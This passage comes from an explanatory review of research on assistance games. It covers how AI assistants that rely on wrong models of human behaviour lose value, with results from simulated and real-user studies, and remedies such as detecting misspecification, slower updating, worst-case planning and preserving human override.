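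When the simulated people really did follow the chainworld model, the AI that assumed this model needed the fewest episodes to match a fully informed AI. An AI that learned the value of each intervention directly, with no human model, needed at least 100 episodes to do better than chance, and a real patient might have given up long before then.

The researchers then made the simulated people differ from the chainworld in one way at a time. The table shows the AI's average reward in the sixth episode for seven of the 12 conditions, with margins of error of roughly 2 to 4 points. Rewards closer to zero are better.

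| How the person differs from the model | Small difference: chainworld | Small difference: best alternative | Large difference: chainworld | Large difference: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies at random | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies at random | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Chance of progress varies at random | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
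| Burden varies at random | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Person sometimes picks a worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Model has the wrong distance to giving up | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Model has the wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

In the other five conditions, which varied the remaining rewards and probabilities, the chainworld AI had the best average at both levels. Small differences therefore seldom removed its advantage, but large ones often did.

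The clearest failure is in the last row, where the person moves around a two-dimensional grid and the AI has to reduce their position to a single number. Because of where the goal is, no single number can give both the distance to the goal and the distance to giving up. An AI that got the distance to the goal wrong did worse than the best alternative, by 11 points when the difference was large. This error shifts the windows, so the AI intervenes where it can't help and does nothing where it could. Getting the distance to giving up wrong did less harm.

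Two of the other rows are weaker evidence about wrong models than they seem. When the burden varied at random, even the fully informed AI earned much less, so part of the drop reflects people who were harder to help. The fifth row may not involve a wrong model, because the simulated people chose by the Boltzmann rule with β at 20 or 5, and the AI's candidate chainworlds seem to have included both noise levels.

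The random variation was also a mild error, because the parameters fluctuated around a fixed average that the AI could learn. A hyperbolic discounter would depart from the model systematically, and the researchers left that case for later work. They also didn't test several errors at once, or people who get used to an intervention and stop responding to it.

All these figures measure the AI's reward, not the human's return. The AI gets 1 if the person reaches the goal and −50 if they give up. It also loses 1 for each step with an intervention and 0.5 for each other step. A lead of 10 points is about what the AI would gain if 20 percentage points fewer people gave up. This reward doesn't include the burden of exercising, so an AI that pushed people through a miserable course of treatment could still score well.

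### Advice based on the wrong bias

An experiment in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* measures the person's own return. De Peuter and Kaski simulated 20 managers who decided how much of three products to make at each of 50 steps. Unsold stock incurred storage costs, and running out lost customers. The managers were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand, to differing degrees. An assistant suggested a decision at each step, and managers were more likely to switch to a suggestion the better it looked to them.

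| Assistant | Manager's average return |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advises, and assumes every manager is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Advises, and assumes no manager is biased | 175.5 |
| Advises, and assumes every manager is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Advises, and infers each manager's bias | 185.5 |
| Makes every decision, and knows the manager's rewards | 187.6 |

An adviser that inferred the manager's bias raised the return by 61.8 compared with no adviser. Advisers that assumed a fixed bias lost between 5.6 and 12.2 of this gain (9% to 20%). This loss was statistically significant, but even a badly mistaken adviser was far better than none. In another condition, an AI watched the manager for ten steps, inferred their rewards and bias, and then took over all decisions. The managers' average return was 165.6, lower than with any of the mistaken advisers.

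The right to refuse probably explains part of this. A manager can usually ignore a poor suggestion from an adviser that has misjudged them, but nothing stops a poor decision by an AI that has taken over. Refusal protects managers less when their own bias keeps them from seeing that a suggestion is bad. The mistaken advisers were also wrong about only one number, and had the correct model of how managers respond to advice.

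In the second task, simulated tourists chose which of 100 sights to visit in a day. About half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. For the first 11 interactions, assistants that assumed everyone had this habit, or that nobody did, performed as well as one that inferred whether each tourist had it. After that, they performed significantly worse. At first, all three recommended interesting sights nearby, which every tourist would accept. The wrong assumptions began to matter only when those sights ran out and the assistants had to decide whether to suggest something further away.

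### When the person is still learning

A wrong model can do more damage when the AI has the final say. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a person chooses one of four options in each of 50 rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the person doesn't know. The robot sees the person's choice and may substitute another, but only the person sees the result. The table shows how much the robot added to the total reward, compared with the person choosing alone.

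| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robots that assume another way of learning | Robot that assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option that has paid best so far | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
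| Favours options that could still turn out to be good | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |

In half of the 20 mismatched pairings behind this table, the person would have done better without the robot. In two others, a robot with the wrong model did very slightly better than the one with the right model. This could not happen if each robot had found the exact best response to its assumed learner, so it must be due to imperfect training.

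The researchers also prove that the loss can continue indefinitely. Suppose a person knows that one option pays half the time. Another pays 80% of the time, but it fails the first few times they try it, so they go back to the familiar one. A robot that assumes the person already knows which option is best will copy their most common choice. From then on, both of them pick the familiar option in every round, and the person loses an average of 0.3 per round. A robot that modelled the person as a learner would occasionally pick the neglected option for them, so they could find out how good it is.

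The person who switches after every failure does poorly alone but gains the most when the robot has the right model of them. Their choices show exactly what happened in the previous round, so a robot with the right model can work out every reward it didn't see and learn almost as well as if it had seen them. In the simulations, the reward this pair missed by not always picking the best option was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner acting alone. The missed reward doubled when the robot assumed that the person already knew the best option.

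### Ignoring the effort of judging a proposal

A human model can also leave out a factor entirely, such as the effort of checking an AI's suggestion. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider users who must check a suggestion before accepting it. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of their code, even a better one, because it would take too long to check. This effort is separate from the override cost c.

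In their model, a user accepts a proposal with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ[gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The gain is how much better the user would find the result, d is how far the proposal departs from the current version, and g turns that distance into a burden. The parameter ρ sets how much the burden matters to this user, and κ sets how decisively they respond. If the user rejects a proposal, the current version stays as it was.

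The paper illustrates this with a gain equal to d, a burden of d², κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The user is then more likely to accept than reject any proposal with d below 2. If the AI can make only one proposal, the best is a change of size 2, which the user accepts half the time, for an average gain of 1. An AI that ignores the effort of checking expects larger changes to be more valuable and more likely to be accepted. If the largest available change has size 5, the AI will propose it and expect the user to accept it 99% of the time. The real user accepts it about once in 1,800 tries, so the average gain is close to zero. The AI may also conclude from the rejections that the user dislikes the change, when it was only too hard to check.

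An AI that knows checking takes effort, but not how much, will learn slowly if it always makes the proposal most likely to succeed. This is because the proposal that reveals most about ρ has a size of about 3, and the user accepts it less than one time in five. The researchers' planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it will learn from a rejection. In simulations where the effort of checking was the main obstacle, it did better than planners that ignored this effort or looked only one proposal ahead.

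### A wrong theory or no theory

If every human model is wrong in some way, an AI might do better to train a neural network to predict what people do, without any theory of how they decide. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, January 2019) tested this for human–robot interaction, with a simulated robot car behind a simulated human driver. One version of the robot used a "theory of mind". It assumed that the driver planned five steps ahead, knew the robot's plan, and wanted to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions. It had to learn only how much weight the driver gave to each aim. The other version used a "black-box" network that made none of these assumptions.

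When the theory was correct, it needed about a hundredth as much data as the network. It also performed better than the network when the driver had blind spots or moved aside too cautiously. But the network outperformed it after about 500 samples if the driver planned only one step ahead, and after 900 if the driver minded cars beside them more than cars behind them. With a driver who panicked and stopped when another car came close, the network eventually performed far better. The researchers concluded that, if the robot has enough data, there is a tipping point beyond which a wrong theory is worse than none.

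*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), the revised version of the paper, reported a different result with a different task. The researchers had noticed that most wrong predictions in the first task still led to the right plan, because they predicted that the driver would move out of the way. In the new task, two trucks block the robot's lane and the lane to its right, so the robot has to merge to the left, ideally in front of the human driver. This time the network never outperformed the theory of mind, however wrong the theory was.

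Both methods began with data on people driving alone. The theory assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it implied that a driver would make room. The network's data had no examples of drivers making room, so its robot waited for the driver to pass. As a result, the robot never collected the data that would have corrected the network, much like the car that kept offering route C. The network matched the theory only when the researchers gave it examples of successful merges.

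The theory wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver, who wanted to stay in front, would slow down. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and merging in front of this driver wasn't worthwhile over so short a period. The false prediction made merging look worthwhile, so the robot merged and earned more reward over the whole journey. The general bound doesn't cover such a case because it assumes that the AI plans perfectly with its model, which means the true model can never do worse than a false one. When planning is imperfect, an error in the human model can offset a planning error or add to it.

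Swamy and colleagues regard their result as partly luck, and expect a network to do better in most tasks once it has enough of the right data. In both versions of the paper, the theory of mind transferred better when a robot trained with one kind of driver met another. Both versions measure only the robot's reward, though the human driver who had to brake for an aggressive merge may well have been worse off.

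### Evidence from real players

All these comparisons used simulated people. *AssistanceZero* tested an assistant with real people, who built houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to infer the house a player had in mind from what they built. If the assistant made the walls too tall and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

Training required a human model to stand in for a player. The researchers found that the most useful models combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Earlier work on assistance games had used human models based on planning or reinforcement learning, which can behave very differently from real people.

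With a simulated player based on imitation, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed. They rated it almost as helpful as an expert human, and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and fine-tuning alone. The study with real players compared different assistants but didn't vary the human model, so it doesn't measure how much return a real person loses when that model is wrong.

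## Ways to limit the loss

Most of the assistants described so far treated their set of human models as complete. An AI can instead check whether any of its models fits, learn and plan more cautiously, use a richer set of models, or rely less on a model of the person. The person can also limit the damage by overriding the AI. Each remedy has a drawback, and most of them require new assumptions about people.

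### Noticing that no model fits

Bayes' rule only compares candidates with one another, so an AI can become sure of the best candidate even when all of them are poor. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a way to detect this. The robot infers the Boltzmann parameter β together with the person's goal, as one of the AIs in the junction example did.

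Bobu and colleagues treat a low β, which usually means that the person chooses unreliably, as a sign that the robot's list of goals may be faulty. If someone's behaviour looks random under every goal on the list, they may be pursuing a goal that isn't on it. Because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, Bobu and colleagues scale the rewards for all the candidate goals to the same overall size so that the robot can compare β between them.

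Suppose a passenger turns left six times and right four times because they are following a scenic road, but the car considers only two goals, the vegan restaurant (left) and the doughnut shop (right). A car with β fixed at 5 becomes 99.995% sure that the passenger is going to the vegan restaurant. A car that also considers β = 0, under which all turns are random, becomes more than 99.999% sure that β is 0, so its belief in the vegan goal stays at about 50%.

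A robot that finds a low β for every goal can stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the input. It can also average over β when it plans, so an input it can't explain hardly changes its belief about the goal.

In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three possible goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right goal with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the three goals, the robot had low confidence in all of them.

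The check failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. The robot could also be too uncertain. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, so the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that goal clearly.

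The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing its arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight that people give to their own effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push almost straight down, so u is close to u* and the estimate is high. Someone who is trying to turn the cup upright may lower the arm by accident. A much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so the estimate is low and the robot learns little about the preferred height. To choose a cutoff for low estimates, the researchers first had to collect pushes whose purpose they knew.

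Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot's model lacked the feature that people were correcting, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and people noticed less unintended learning. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. People's ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood them also did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, because a robot that learns nothing from a correction to the cup's angle will still hold the cup at the wrong angle.

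The greatest drawback of the method in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) is that a robot may be able to explain the input even though the true goal is missing from its hypothesis space. More flexible models make this more likely. More varied input helps, but an AI that chooses its own actions may not get any, like the car that kept offering route C.

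### Updating more slowly

An AI that doubts its models can give each observation less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, do this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(model | data) ∝ P(model) × P(data | model)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the AI never learns. In the earlier detour example, the AI reached odds of about 740 to 1 in favour of a false model after 50 trips. With η = 0.4 the odds would be 14 to 1, and with η = 0.1 about 2 to 1. Unlike assuming a lower β, lowering η only slows the learning and leaves each model's predictions unchanged.

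Grünwald and van Ommen tested the idea on curve fitting, not on human models. The true curve was a flat line. About half the data points lay exactly on it and the rest were scattered around it, but every candidate model assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was still the best candidate by KL divergence. Even so, ordinary updating favoured increasingly complicated curves as the data accumulated, and predicted badly. The usual result that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting candidate requires conditions that can fail when the set of models is this large.

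The SafeBayes algorithm chooses the learning rate η from the data by checking how well the beliefs formed from earlier points predict later ones. In one example with 100 points, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did about as well as ordinary updating.

This remedy may do less for an AI with a short list of wrong human models. A fixed η below 1 doesn't change which model the AI ends up favouring. With η = 0.1, the AI in the detour example would typically need 500 trips instead of 50 to reach odds of 740 to 1 in favour of a false model. SafeBayes chooses a low η only when the posterior fails to settle, so it would be unlikely to choose one here. Slower updating would give the person more time to object before the AI became certain, but it would also slow the AI's learning when the right model was on its list.

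### Planning for the worst case

An AI can also act cautiously by choosing the action with the best worst-case return over its candidate models, rather than the best average return. The table applies this to the three-route example, where the passenger wrongly prefers route C and the car is unsure of the effort cost c. For each value of c, regret is the return from the best offer minus the passenger's return.

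| Route offered | Return if c = 1 | Return if c = 2 | Return if c = 4 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A car that maximises the lowest possible return offers C, which is no better than having no car to help, and it learns nothing about c. A car that minimises the largest possible regret offers B. This is the best offer if c is 2, and otherwise it leaves the passenger at most 2 worse off than the best offer would.

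These guarantees cover only the models on the list. Suppose c is really 2 but the car considers only 1 and 4. Maximising the lowest return still leads the car to offer C, and the passenger gets 4. Minimising the largest regret now leads it to offer A, and the passenger overrides it and gets 2. If the car considered only 4 and 5, both rules would lead it to offer A. Adding models extends the protection but can make worst-case planning too cautious to be useful.

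### Learning biases from data

Adding c = 2 to the car's list would solve its problem, but designers can't list every way people make mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases instead. They trained a neural network to predict a person's moves from a map and its rewards. To infer unknown rewards, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until it predicted the observed moves.

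Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their biases, so the method needs further assumptions. One is that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. The researchers tried two ways of adding to this assumption. In the first, the AI is given the rewards for some tasks and uses those tasks to learn how the person plans. In the second, it is given no rewards and starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

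The study simulated 12 kinds of people in random mazes. Six chose the best action according to their own calculations: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred rewards.

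| How the AI models the person's planning | People without noise | Noisy people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planners | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational planners | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner, then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no such starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
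| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model. But when people's decisions had no noise, the exact calculation did best even though it ignored their biases, because the network's approximations did more harm than the wrong assumption. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle way between flexible learning and knowledge of particular biases, at least until such networks improved.

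The fifth row illustrates the main objection to flexible models, which is that many combinations of network and rewards can explain the same moves when both are free to change. When the person was an optimal planner, this network predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned 98% of the maximum. A set of models can therefore include the true one without giving the AI any way to identify it.

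### Covering a person's beliefs

How close to the truth does a richer model have to be? Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this question for a person who rates an AI's behaviour but may misunderstand what it did. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each of which the person likes or dislikes to some degree:

rating = Σ (strength the person believes the feature has) × (reward for the feature)

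true return = Σ (strength the feature really has) × (reward for the feature)

One of their examples is a reviewer who overlooks a security flaw in a program. Suppose a valid program is worth 3 to the reviewer and a flaw is worth −5. The reviewer misses the flaw in one valid program and rates it 3. An AI that knows the value of validity, but assumes the reviewer saw the flaw, will conclude that flaws don't matter to the reviewer. An AI that knows the reviewer missed it will draw no conclusion about flaws. If the reviewer then notices a flaw in another valid program and rates it −2, the second AI can work out that a flaw is worth −5.

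Nobody knows exactly what a reviewer notices or which features they have in mind, so Lang and Forré define two weaker conditions. A belief model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and returns that the true model allows. It is "complete" if the ratings leave no doubt about the returns. They prove that if a model satisfies both conditions, any feature rewards that reproduce the ratings also give the correct returns, even if the AI's features differ from the person's.

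These conditions can conflict, because a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a 2 × 2 grid. An evaluator watches from one side and can't tell which row the hand is in, but doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model that gives every arrangement its own reward covers the evaluator's beliefs, but it also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two arrangements look the same to the evaluator, so these rewards cancel out in the ratings. The ambiguity disappears once the model has to give equivalent arrangements equal rewards.

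For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large neural network as the features, because simple linear formulas can often recover human concepts from them. To model what a person overlooks, designers could prompt the network to imitate a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré have not tested this. Their theorem requires exact covering and exact ratings, so it gives no guarantee for a model that almost covers the truth. The theorem also concerns how people judge behaviour, so an assistant would still need another model to predict when people will override it.

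### Relying less on a fixed human model

Two papers from July 2026 take different approaches to assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

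The assistant runs a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each human action and updates that copy with the reward that follows. It needs no list of goals or model of the human, but it must observe the reward, which many of the assistants in earlier sections had to infer.

The researchers compare the result with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63:

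assistance regret = 0.63 × (reward from the best pair) − (reward received)

They prove that this regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two parties first agree on a code that lets the human announce a new plan through a series of actions, the regret grows only as about √T, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 0.63 unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

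This guarantee can be weak in practice. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed long-run average is only about 0.57, less than the 0.6 a person might earn with an assistant that always did the same thing.

The guarantee also requires strong assumptions about the human, who must know their own preference and the reward function and follow a prescribed algorithm. This algorithm uses past preferences to compute a good plan for both parties, carries out the human's part, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Nature must also fix the sequence of preferences before the game starts, so the assistant's behaviour can't influence what the human wants.

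Suppose someone wants tea half the time and coffee half the time, but makes the same gesture for both. The assistant can't be right more than half the time on average, whereas it would always be right if the two of them used a different gesture for each drink. The person's reward of 0.5 per round is below the guaranteed 0.63 because they didn't follow the algorithm.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep a list of possible goals but change what the robot assumes about the person's actions. A "literal" robot assumes the person acts as if working alone. Their "pragmatic" robot assumes the person chooses actions partly to show a literal robot what they want.

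In the example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot must each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person goes first, and each block is worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong.

Someone working alone on the wide shape would always start at the side, while someone working on the tall shape could start with either block. If the literal robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the raised belief is still below 1/2, so the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, and someone who wants the wide one cannot correct it.

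The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, where a misunderstanding was less likely. It therefore treats a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint result if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The proof also assumes that the true goal is among the goals the robot considers, that both parties know the robot's initial beliefs, and that the person anticipates how a literal robot would respond and chooses perfectly on that basis.

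If the person isn't trying to teach, the pragmatic robot can do more harm than the literal one. Suppose b is 0.2 and people do want the wide shape 20% of the time. If they act as if working alone, the literal robot earns 1.6 on average out of a possible 2, because it fails only those who want the wide shape. The pragmatic robot earns 1.2, because it misreads half of those who want the tall one. If people do teach, the pragmatic robot earns the full 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who tested the method only on this block-building example, defend the pragmatic robot partly because it gives people more control, since whichever shape they want, some action will get it.

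### Keeping the human able to override

An override can protect a person even when the AI's human model is badly wrong, because it depends on the person's own judgement. As in Food Shelter, someone who is right about the task and overrides whenever that is worth the effort cost c loses at most c per step. With a discount factor of γ, their total loss compared with acting alone is therefore at most

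c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.05, this limit is 1, out of a maximum possible return of 20 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the general bound on the loss from a wrong human model, it doesn't depend on how wrong the model is. But if c is 1, the limit is 20, which is the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing.

A person who misjudges the value of actions by up to δ can lose up to (c + 2δ)/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. If δ is 0.1 in the same example, the limit rises from 1 to 5. The person's mistakes could cause some of this loss even without the AI.

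The protection is weaker when overriding takes a lot of effort, even if people know that a proposal is bad. Suppose a faulty car proposes a route worth 0 to a passenger who knows that another is worth 4, and the effort of overriding the car subtracts c from what they get. If c is 1, the passenger overrides the car and gets 3. If c is 3, they still override it but get only 1. If c is 5, they accept the bad route and get 0.

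Over-reliance can remove the protection even when overriding is easy. If c is 1 but the passenger checks only one proposal in ten, the car's mistake reduces their return by 3.7 on average, compared with 1 if they check every proposal. Checking also doesn't help if people can't recognise a mistake. For example, the reviewer can reject the program, but won't have a reason to if they miss the security flaw.

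An AI that discounts input it can't explain should still obey an override. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a child the robot can't recognise, the arm should move, even if the robot learns nothing about its goals from the push.

Making the AI easier to override limits the harm from its mistakes, but it also makes it easier for the person to reject good help, such as the detour around the doughnut shop. Designers who can influence how much effort an override takes therefore have to weigh how often the AI will be wrong against how often the person will be.
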